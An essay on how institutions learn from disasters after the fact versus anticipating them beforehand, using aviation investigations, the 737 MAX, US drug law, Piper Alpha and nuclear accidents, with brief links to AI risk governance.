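# Reactive and anticipatory competence: learning from disasters and acting before them

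## What separates reactive from anticipatory competence?

Institutions that manage dangerous technologies become safe through reactive and anticipatory competence. Reactive competence is the ability to find the causes of a harm after it happens and prevent it from recurring. For example, investigators trace a plane crash to a faulty part, and the regulator then grounds every aircraft that carries it. Anticipatory competence is the ability to identify and reduce a danger before it causes harm, as when diplomats negotiate a treaty against a weapon that nobody has yet used.

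The investigators and the diplomats act at different times and on different evidence. The investigators have wreckage, flight recordings and a list of the dead, and anyone who doubts their findings can examine the same wreckage. The diplomats have the physics of the weapon, perhaps some test results, and an argument about what armies would do with it. They cannot point to a victim as proof, and if the treaty works, they will never be able to. This difference matters in current debates about AI because some people argue that the first serious failure of an AI system might leave no chance to try again.

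Many public bodies need both competences against the same hazard. Lodge, in *The Public Management of Risk*, treats how much flood defence to build as a decision about anticipation, and how to handle the flood and its aftermath as a decision about resilience. In the English floods of July 2007, the water stopped two centimetres short of a critical electricity substation, whose loss would have meant evacuating up to 1.5 million people. Flood barriers were widely available because planners had foreseen a flood, but some never arrived because planners had not foreseen that the access roads would be under water.

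### Where the distinction comes from

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted "trial and error", in which people try new things, accept that some will go wrong, and correct the ones that do, with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything new until someone has shown that it will do no harm. Lodge describes the precautionary principle as reversing the burden of proof in much the same way.

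Wildavsky had used the phrase nine years earlier in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter about the breakdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania. He argued there that without error there is no learning. Scientists advance by rejecting hypotheses, and voters improve government by removing officials who have failed. He also argued that people can anticipate a risk from experience or from theory, but have only theory where experience is too dangerous to gather. Theory must cover far more possibilities, because the evils that might occur are endless compared with those that have occurred. An investigator works backwards from one event to its causes, while someone trying to anticipate works forwards from a technology to a great many possible events, most of which will never happen.

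Wildavsky's later chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* described anticipation as trying to predict and prevent dangers that are still hypothetical, and resilience as the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. Resilience is somewhat broader than reactive competence, which also requires finding the cause of a disaster and dealing with it. A town that rebuilds after every flood is resilient even if it never works out why the river keeps rising. Wildavsky thought resilience was the worse strategy only when people know what the danger is, when it will come, how to counter it and how much to do, and then act accordingly. He doubted that they often know all this, and he thought that guarding against everything would cost too much.

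The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, made a similar distinction but favored anticipation for existential risks, which he defines as those whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The reactive approach is to see what happens, limit the damage and learn from the experience. Bostrom calls this approach "unworkable" for existential risks because such a disaster leaves no opportunity to learn. He wants a proactive approach, which requires foresight about new kinds of threat and a willingness to make financial and moral sacrifices to prevent them.

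Bostrom also argues that people formed their attitudes to risk, and built their institutions, through long experience with dangerous animals, epidemics, car accidents and wars. Humanity survived all of these, so it could manage them by trial and error. Nobody has yet witnessed an existential disaster, and Bostrom suspects that human fear is badly calibrated to one for this reason. His earliest man-made example is the first atomic bomb test, which some people worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as a risk because a decision-maker can act only on the probabilities that seem right at the time. Anyone who acts early may therefore take sensible precautions against a danger that turns out never to have existed.

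Wildavsky and Bostrom disagree less than their slogans suggest. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. In an earlier essay, *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe, people would have to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover". They worried that a society attempting this might miss the one evil that destroys it, or use up its resources on evils that never arrive. Both sides accept that some dangers call for anticipation, but they dispute how many do and whether anyone can identify them beforehand.

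### The Collingridge dilemma

An institution that wants to act early faces a difficulty that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains, Collingridge held that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have those effects and are able to change it. He argued that these two conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive.

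His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Later generations could see the damage but found it very hard to do anything about it. The difficulty is partly technical, because other technologies develop around an established one and changing it means changing them too. It is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a widely used technology creates groups with an interest in keeping it.

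The dilemma means that anticipation suffers from a lack of knowledge and reaction from a lack of control. This is why the definition of reactive competence includes more than finding causes. A body that publishes an excellent report on what went wrong but cannot get anyone to act on it meets only half of the definition.

Collingridge thought it hopeless to improve prediction and instead advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct. He considered a decision easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake imposes only small costs that they can remove quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list related advice from his work, such as keeping several technical options open. A system of many small production units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large ones.

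Croy objects that this remedy requires prediction, which Collingridge had given up on. Making a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer cannot decide how much to spend without some idea of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If people in 1908 could not foresee air pollution, they could not have estimated the cost of monitoring for it either. Croy adds that some consequences are easier to predict than others. The electric car of 1990 was new in a sense, but after eighty years of cars, anyone could forecast its consequences much better than those of the car in 1908. The objection seems right, and it greatly weakens the strict form of the dilemma, which treats ignorance as complete until it is too late.

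History does not support the strict form either. *Social Control of Technological Risks* surveys some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks rather well. Regulators often acted late, letting millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began cleaning them up, but they did catch up. The article counts this as success only if nature can tolerate the delay. Catching up does not help where damage arrives as a sudden collapse or cannot be undone.

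### From one valve to all pressure vessels

Croy's electric car suggests a way reaction can turn into anticipation. Suppose a valve sticks and a boiler bursts. An owner who replaces the valve has learned about one case. An engineer might instead learn about a whole class of failures by asking what makes any pressure vessel burst, and arrive at rules for wall thickness, weld quality and relief valve capacity. These rules apply to vessels that no one has designed yet, including some in factories that have never had an accident, so the engineer's reaction to one failure also anticipates others.

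Learning of this kind probably accounts for a large share of what looks like foresight. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the most successful regulation of the past forty years mostly dealt with new technologies that cause harm in familiar ways. A factory may use a new process, but it still burns fuel and leaves waste, and chemists already know what the waste does in a river. As the article puts it, even disruptive innovation "does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge himself thought the knowledge people need to avoid big mistakes may be knowledge about a class of similar decisions, which can exist before anyone knows much about the technology.

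Class-level learning stops working when the mechanism of harm is new. According to the same article, nearly all the hardest environmental disputes of the past half century began when scientists discovered that a widely used material or activity did damage in a way no one had known about. Examples include smog from car exhausts and the destruction of the ozone layer by chlorofluorocarbons. The chemical industry had plenty of experience with toxic substances, but rules about toxicity would not have caught chlorofluorocarbons, which did their damage in the stratosphere. The article concludes that a new mechanism of harm predicts trouble better than a new technology does.

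People can also learn about hazards in general. Nuclear engineers and aircraft designers cannot list every way their systems might fail, because the systems are too complex. They build several layers of protection into the equipment, operating procedures and training, so that a failure in one layer does not lead to disaster. This gives some protection even against failures that nobody foresaw. It is expensive and rather imprecise, and in these industries it depends on favourable conditions: a fairly small number of facilities or standardised designs, competent operators, and a public that agrees the risk needs strict control.

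Whether a competence is reactive or anticipatory depends on which harm one has in mind. A pressure-vessel code is written in response to boilers that have burst, but it is also meant to prevent explosions in boilers that have not. How far the lessons of past accidents apply to an unfamiliar technology depends on whether it can cause harm by a mechanism those accidents have already exposed.

### What makes a failure survivable

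Reactive learning starts from a survivable failure, one that leaves enough people and institutions intact to study it and correct the cause. This idea draws heavily on Bostrom's sorting of risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). Those affected can recover from or cope with an endurable harm, but a terminal harm destroys or permanently cripples them. For an individual, Bostrom's chart lists a stolen car as endurable and death as terminal. For a country, the corresponding examples are a recession and a genocide.

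People can learn from a disaster only if those who would investigate it survive and are still able to do the work. An air crash can kill everyone on board and still leave investigators to study it. The Chernobyl reactor fire of 1986 killed roughly thirty-five people soon afterwards, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the projected deaths from radiation-induced cancers at about 4,000. It was a catastrophe for the region, but reactor operators and regulators everywhere else could still study what had happened. An existential disaster would also reach the investigators, even if it did not kill everyone. Bostrom considers a nuclear war that some people survive while civilisation collapses. Survivors living under stone-age conditions could not redesign the command system that failed.

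People must survive a disaster to learn from it, but survival may not be enough. They also need to be able to recognize the failure and identify its cause, which can take decades when the harm is slow and spread out. Through the 1960s and 1970s, researchers were still working out how acidifying pollution travels and where it falls. People must also be able to change the cause once they find it, which again raises Collingridge's problem of control. They can learn very little from a harm that is endurable in Bostrom's sense if the evidence is scattered or the industry responsible has become too entrenched to change.

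### Reading a safety record

An institution's success in dealing with past accidents is weak evidence that it can handle a danger that has not yet caused any. Its record includes only failures that left people able to investigate them. Responding to accidents also takes particular skills, such as reconstructing events from physical evidence and getting operators to adopt a fix once the need is obvious. To act before any harm, an institution has to judge between theories without an accident to settle the matter, and persuade people to make sacrifices for a benefit they will never see. Some institutions may be good at both.

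A long period without disaster is not very informative either. Suppose an industry has a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe each year, and the years are independent. The chance that it gets through forty years without one is 0.99^40, or about 67%. If the annual risk were ten times smaller, the chance would be about 96%. Forty years without a catastrophe therefore favour the lower estimate by less than one and a half to one, which would hardly sway anyone with good reasons to believe the higher one. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the same point about civilian nuclear power, arguing that a low death toll does not prove that rare and severe risks are well managed, and that a few decades might not be long enough to tell.

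The absence of disaster is just as hard to interpret when an institution did act in advance. In the 1970s scientists paused some of the first experiments with recombinant DNA, in which they combined genetic material from different organisms, while experts considered whether a modified organism might spread catastrophically. The work resumed under tighter laboratory rules and nothing terrible happened. The experts may have judged the risk correctly, or there may have been no risk. The article also allows that the researchers may have taken a gamble and been lucky.

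Reactive experience helps when small failures resemble large ones. Civil aviation and nuclear power produce many minor failures, and the people who track them learn how a severe accident could happen. According to the article, this gives the good reputation of these industries "a fair degree of empirical foundation". Even an existential risk can have smaller precedents. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help people estimate the probability of one large enough to destroy our species, but he says that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

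## How did aviation become safer by studying its crashes?

Commercial aviation is the standard example of reactive competence, and its record is long enough to measure. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, certifies aircraft designs and oversees airlines. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, cannot make rules. By law it must investigate accidents, determine their probable causes and issue safety recommendations, according to the opening pages of its *Runway Overrun During Landing* (2008), a report on a regional jet accident in Michigan.

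Separating investigators from the regulator matters because a crash may be partly the regulator's fault. The FAA may have approved a poor design or failed to notice that an airline was training its pilots badly, and investigators who worked for the FAA would have to report their own employer's mistakes. Proposals for an AI investigation board include the same separation.

### From one crash to new rules

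The crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 shows how the process works and where it gets held up. On the night of 12 February 2009, the twin-engine turboprop was approaching Buffalo, New York, when it crashed into a house about five nautical miles from the airport, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

Airliners carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound, both in casings that can survive an impact, and investigators can use them to reconstruct most flights in detail. Ordinary records help too. AIN (2010), an aviation news service, reported that the Colgan captain had logged into the company's scheduling computer at 3:10 a.m. on the day of the accident, and that the first officer had travelled overnight to Newark, where the flight began. The airline had told them to report at 1:30 p.m. High winds cancelled their first two flights, and the tower did not clear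 them for takeoff until 9:18 p.m.

The board next determines a probable cause. As the plane slowed on its approach, the stick shaker rattled the control column to warn that the wings were about to stall, or lose lift. Pilots avoid a stall by lowering the nose, but the captain pulled back, a reaction that investigators attributed to "startle and confusion", according to AVweb's *NTSB Concludes Pilot's Actions Caused Colgan Crash*. The NTSB's *Loss of Control on Approach* names his response as the probable cause and lists four contributing factors. The crew did not monitor their airspeed, they broke the rule against unrelated conversation at critical stages of a flight, the captain managed the flight poorly, and Colgan's procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions were inadequate.

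Even with good evidence, one crash can reveal a hazard without showing how much it matters. In the NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2010), investigators concluded that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots, but they could not determine how much, or how far it explained the pilots' mistakes. Board members disagreed over whether to count fatigue as a contributing factor.

The board then made 25 new recommendations to the FAA. It wanted low-speed warnings that pilots could both see and hear, simulator training in full and unexpected stalls, better training records, and measures against fatigue among pilots who commute long distances. Most of these covered every US airline, not only Colgan, so the findings from one accident could change the whole industry.

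Crash investigations can make flying safer only if the regulator acts on them. In 2003 the NTSB asked for better low-speed alerts, and in 2007 it asked for simulator training with the stick pusher, a device that forces the nose down in a stall. It classed the FAA's response to both requests as unacceptable. AVweb reported that the board's chair, Deborah Hersman, was frustrated that the FAA often failed to act on recommendations. As an independent investigator, the NTSB can criticize the FAA openly, but it cannot force the FAA to act.

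The best-known rule to follow the Colgan 3407 crash came from Congress, not the investigators. A law passed in 2010 led the FAA, in 2013, to require most new airline pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience. Jack Daleo explains in *NTSB Slams NYT Magazine Article On Aviation Safety* that the NTSB publicly corrected a magazine writer in 2026 for listing this requirement among the results of its recommendations. The crash therefore changed the rules through both the investigators' findings and public pressure on Congress, and the changes did not always match.

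When the fault lies in the aircraft, the FAA has a faster tool, the airworthiness directive. This binding order requires the operators of every aircraft of a given type to take steps such as inspecting or replacing a part or following a new procedure.

### How much safer flying has become

The longest record comes from Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, who calculated the chance that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die on the journey. MIT News reports their figures in *Study*, and the last column below is calculated by division.

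| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Passengers in the latest period were about 39 times safer than those in the first. Barnett prefers this measure to deaths per mile or accidents per flight hour because it measures what a passenger would want to know. It includes deaths from deliberate attacks as well as accidents. The researchers separately estimated deaths from Covid-19 caught on planes.

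The figures do not show how much of the improvement came from studying crashes. Barnett suggests several causes, including collision-avoidance systems, extensive training, and the work of the FAA and the NTSB. In 2018–22 the death risk per boarding was 36.5 times higher in the group of countries with the weakest records than in the group with the best. Accident reports are mostly public, so airlines in the weaker group could in principle use the same lessons, and Barnett notes that doing so might help them catch up faster. The gap suggests that knowing the lessons does little to improve safety without regulators and airlines able to apply them.

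A series of disasters in the 1990s led the US aviation industry to study its crashes together. Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents that killed 841 people, according to FAA analyst Robert Matthews in AeroSafety World (2007). A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. In 1997 the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) to pursue that goal.

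The team started with the accident types that killed the most people. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising it. Analysts took ten well-documented accident reports from several countries, wrote out the sequence of events in each, and marked every mistake or omission. They proposed 106 interventions and scored how well each would work. Another group then assessed which ones airlines could afford, install on time and get the public to accept.

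This is the class-level learning described in the pressure-vessel example, and it worked very well for this type of accident. One of the main remedies was a system that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. According to AeroSafety World (2009), no aircraft with a working system of this kind had had such an accident by early 2009.

The FAA reports in *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. *Fatality Risk Overview*, a presentation by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, defines fatality risk as the sum of the shares of people on board who died in each accident, divided by the number of flights. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1 and one that kills half counts as 0.5. From 1987 to 2000, US airlines had 62 accidents with deaths on board over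 about 118 million departures. The shares added up to 43.9, which is equivalent to roughly one crash that killed everyone on board for every 2.7 million flights.

The 83% figure should be read with some care, since it comes from the team itself and NASA quotes it from a nomination for an aviation award. The team's earlier figure, a 73% reduction by 2007, came partly from a model. Analysts estimated how much each safety project would have reduced the risk of each past accident, then tracked which projects airlines had adopted. The actual rate of fatal accidents had fallen by about 65% when the ten years ended, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007). Even that may be too high, since the newspaper's rounded figures, from one accident in nearly 2 million departures to one in about 4.5 million, imply a fall of under 60%. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities,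 not just the team's work.

The measured improvement also depends on the starting point. Barnett (2015) found that the death risk per flight on US airlines fell by 95% between 1994–96 and 2007–15, from 1 in 2.9 million to 1 in 56.1 million. But 1994–96 was an unusually bad period, and some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. With a longer baseline, the fall is still around 80%, before any allowance for changes in the number of flights. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 13.9 planeloads in 23 years, or about 0.6 a year, against about 3.1 a year from 1987 to 2000. So the improvement is real, but nobody can say exactly how much of it the team produced.

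Recent US data show no clear reversal of the gains in safety. The collision over the Potomac River in January 2025, which killed 67 people, ended almost sixteen years without a major fatal crash of a US passenger airline. In the 2026 article that the NTSB criticised, James Fallows argued that the foundations of the safety record may be cracking. Daleo compared this claim with official data. The NTSB counted 1,176 civil aviation accidents in 2024, 1,156 in 2025 and 993 in 2026 by the autumn. The rate of runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be, was 30 per million takeoffs and landings in 2024 and 2025, and 26 so far in 2026. There were 22 of the most serious incursions in 2023, 7 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 10 so far in 2026.

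These numbers are only a partial answer to Fallows. The accident counts include private flying, which has far more accidents than the airlines, and there are too few serious incursions to show a trend. One airline disaster in sixteen years is not enough evidence to tell whether the underlying risk has risen.

### Why the method suits flying

Reactive learning needs repetition. With 118 million departures and dozens of fatal accidents to draw on, the safety team could sort crashes into types and later check whether each type had become rarer. This method becomes less useful as crashes become rarer. By 2006 there were so few fatal crashes that two accidents were largely responsible for the FAA missing its three-year target, FlightGlobal reported. The rate was 0.020 fatal accidents per 100,000 departures, against a goal of 0.018. By then, CAST had begun to look for risks in confidential reports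 and other records of flights that had not crashed.

The losses from a crash are also limited, so society can recover from even the worst one. The wreckage usually lies in one place, and the recorders usually survive. Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed in a residential neighbourhood, and the National Transportation Safety Board agreed on a probable cause within a year.

Thousands of aircraft and crews use the same few models, so a directive can spread the lessons of a crash to all of them at once. But airlines with the same equipment can still differ in competence. *Airline Safety*, a study of the years after the US government deregulated its airlines, found that new jet carriers collectively had twelve times the death risk per flight of the established ones in 1979–86. This cut the progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half. Much of what the industry had learned evidently consisted of habits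 at the older airlines, which new firms had to acquire.

Passengers could also choose not to fly. After a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, ticket sales for flights on that model fell by 36% in two weeks. The crashes of the mid-1990s caused what Matthews calls a crisis of public confidence, which gave airlines a commercial reason to cooperate. People who cannot avoid a risk have much less influence over whoever creates it. The safety team also estimated that its programme would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and reduce the cost of accidents by more than $670 million every year.

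### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed soon after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor gave a false reading of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing had equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when this angle became too large, but most MAX pilots did not know it existed. Because of the false reading, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

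Investigators found the mechanism quickly. On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive telling crews how to respond if the aircraft's stabilizer, the tail surface that MCAS moved, began to run away. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, by the committee's Democratic majority, the FAA had already concluded that a permanent fix required a design change. FAA officials removed the name MCAS from the draft directive because, they later said, an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive did not adequately explain the fault to pilots or require training on it.

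In December 2018 FAA staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could suffer more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths, even with the directive in force. The estimate assumed 4,800 aircraft flying over about 30 years and one crew in 100 failing to respond correctly. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019 and let the fleet keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in the five months after the first crash, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

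Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, said the FAA had ["rolled the dice"], according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). The agency replied that it had used the analysis to confirm that its directive was the right step. This defence deserves more consideration than it usually gets, because officials who believed the estimate would have seen a small risk over a short period. Fifteen crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years is about one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. On that estimate, with fewer than 400 aircraft flying for the eight months until the expected fix, the chance of another crash was roughly 3%. It would have been somewhat higher in practice because the fleet would have taken years to reach 4,800.

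The weak point was the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If half had failed, the same calculation would have predicted more than one crash before July. There were reasons to doubt the lower figure. Two crews had met the fault on the Lion Air aircraft. One landed safely and the other crashed the next day, though neither had the directive to guide them. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result. Boeing also had a financial reason to trust pilots, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not switch freely between the MAX and the previous 737.

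The Lion Air crash showed the FAA what could cause such an accident, but not how often it would happen. Until a fix arrived, officials had to predict how crews would behave in an emergency that very few had faced. This was an anticipatory judgment, and making it poorly undid much of the benefit of a quick investigation. The FAA also demanded stronger evidence for stopping flights than for continuing them. It kept the 737 MAX flying on an untested guess about how pilots would respond, yet the day after the Ethiopian crash it said it had no data from which to draw conclusions. Regulators in other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA, which did so only after a second risk assessment.

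Neither crash appears in the US airline statistics, because both airlines were foreign. A country's safety record can look excellent while an aircraft its regulator approved is having fatal crashes abroad.

When an independent committee reviewed how the FAA assesses risk, the agency's managers declined to discuss their faulty December 2018 analysis of the 737 MAX, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The committee recommended improvements to the method without being able to examine its most important failure.

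## Which disasters change the rules, and which do not?

Commercial aviation had enough crashes for regulators to revise its rules gradually. Most industries have few disasters, and their rules tend to change in jumps, when one event leads a government to regulate a whole class of hazards. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly say that new regulatory laws follow tragedies or scandals. In the usual account, a dramatic event shows the public the harm an unregulated market can do, and the outcry pushes politicians to act. This account is easy to believe if one looks only at the disasters that changed the law and ignores those that did not.

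### A poisonous medicine and the drug laws

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous (Ballentine 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The company's laboratory checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody tested whether it was safe, and no law required them to. More than 100 people in 15 states died within two months, many of them children with sore throats.

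The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned almost its whole field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles, and they recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons. The agency could legally seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol, and the company would have broken no law if the label had read "solution".

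A bill to replace the 1906 drug law had been stuck in Congress for five years, according to *Part II*, a chapter of the FDA's own history. After the deaths, Congress strengthened the bill's drug provisions and passed it, and President Roosevelt signed it in June 1938. Manufacturers now had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. This rule went further than a ban on diethylene glycol in medicines would have, because it also covered drugs nobody had yet invented.

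Earlier poisonings did not have this effect. In 1937 the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for some years and still was. But those injuries had accumulated slowly, whereas the elixir killed its victims within weeks and chemists at the American Medical Association soon identified the poison.

The 1938 law proved its worth in 1960, when Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already available in dozens of countries. According to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, the medical reviewer Frances Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and refused to approve the drug, despite constant pressure from the company. About a year later, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Tantibanchachai's *US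 Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* explains that Kelsey had noticed German reports of side effects and asked for data on the drug's safety in pregnancy. The law required the company to prove that the drug was safe, so she could refuse approval without proving that it caused deformities.

The law still depended on the person applying it. Helen Taussig, the American paediatric cardiologist who reported on the German cases, was convinced that the US system would have let thalidomide through. The law also exempted drugs that companies were still testing, and according to the Cato Institute practically nobody supervised the tests. Richardson-Merrell used the exemption to give more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having deformed infants.

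This near disaster changed the law again. In July 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver told the press about thalidomide to revive his drug bill, which was losing momentum. Congress passed the bill's amendments that year, requiring companies to give the FDA detailed plans for human trials and to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe. Tantibanchachai reports that new drug approvals fell from an average of 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the following decade, and that critics blamed the amendments.

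### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the British North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found failures of management throughout. The platform had no procedure for shift handovers, and workers often ignored the permit system meant to control maintenance jobs. Twenty-five years later, he said the lessons of previous accidents "had not been followed through", according to Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*.

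One of those lessons was already law on land. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) traces it to an explosion that killed 28 workers at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, in 1974, and a release of dioxin at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. Both led to European rules on major hazards, and from 1984 British operators of dangerous sites had to submit safety reports to the regulator. The government did not extend these rules offshore until after another disaster, although oil platforms have the same risks of fire and explosion as chemical plants and their workers have far fewer ways to escape.

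Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. The most important was the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. The operator must identify every hazard that could cause a major accident, estimate the risks, and show that it has reduced them to the lowest level "reasonably practicable". In British law this means the operator can decline a further precaution only if it proves that the cost would be out of proportion to the risk. Barrell, who then headed the offshore division of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, stressed that an offshore safety case had to persuade the regulator, whereas the onshore reports only had to supply information. After November 1995 nobody could legally run an installation without a safety case that HSE had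 accepted.

A disaster forced this anticipatory competence on the offshore industry, and its results are harder to measure than those of accident investigation. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) compared predicted deaths before and after planned improvements in 13 safety cases that had usable figures. The predicted total fell by about 70%, from 4 deaths a year to 1.19. For an average worker on these installations, the predicted annual risk of death fell from roughly 1 in 560 to 1 in 1,900. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement.

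The companies made these predictions themselves, in a study by the regulator that ran the system. The 13 installations employed about 8% of the offshore workforce. HSE acknowledged that credit was hard to assign, since companies had also changed their practices because of the shock of Piper Alpha, the inquiry and ordinary commercial pressure. In a separate survey, nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management. The cost was more certain, at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

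By March 1995 HSE's assessors had sent operators 13 notices of problems that they had to resolve before HSE would accept a safety case, and 575 notices of problems that might prevent acceptance. Some managers complained about the system's paperwork, but the notices also led operators to fit new equipment and improve fire protection on escape routes, in most cases without anyone having been hurt first.

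### Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectors

A disaster can also change rules that governments don't write. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after an equipment fault and mistakes by its operators, who had not heard about a similar malfunction at another American plant in 1977. The accident released very little radiation and killed nobody at the time, but around 140,000 people left the area and many utilities cancelled planned reactors.

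In December 1979 American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. INPO sends teams, including staff from other utilities, to evaluate how a plant operates, and it lets the companies' chief executives see how they compare. Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. Operators of good plants therefore have a strong reason to put pressure on operators of bad ones. INPO works largely in private, so outsiders have to take more on trust than they do with a public regulator.

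INPO was created in response to one accident, but it inspects for all kinds of weaknesses, including ones that have not yet caused trouble. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world copied it by forming the World Association of Nuclear Operators.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

The explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe. The Soviet government tried to hide it, and other countries learned of it two days later, when workers at a Swedish power plant detected unusual radiation. Five months later, on 26 September, governments adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body for nuclear cooperation. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help.

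Diplomats rarely work this quickly. They could partly because the IAEA had already done the hard work, publishing voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, and because the Soviet Union was already a member. The subject was also relatively easy, because both conventions deal with what happens after an accident. Neither would have made the Chernobyl reactor safer. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994, and even that relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports.

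Fukushima had a weaker effect on international law. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at the Japanese plant, and three reactors melted down. IAEA members responded with a non-binding action plan. The accident changed much more within individual countries. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and Germany decided to close all its reactors.

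In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, warned that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site, a figure they calculated from a government earthquake forecast. The plant's defences assumed a wave of about 6 metres. Managers asked an engineering society to study the question further and built no new protection in the meantime. TEPCO told the regulator about the figure only four days before the disaster. The wave that arrived was about 14 to 15 metres high.

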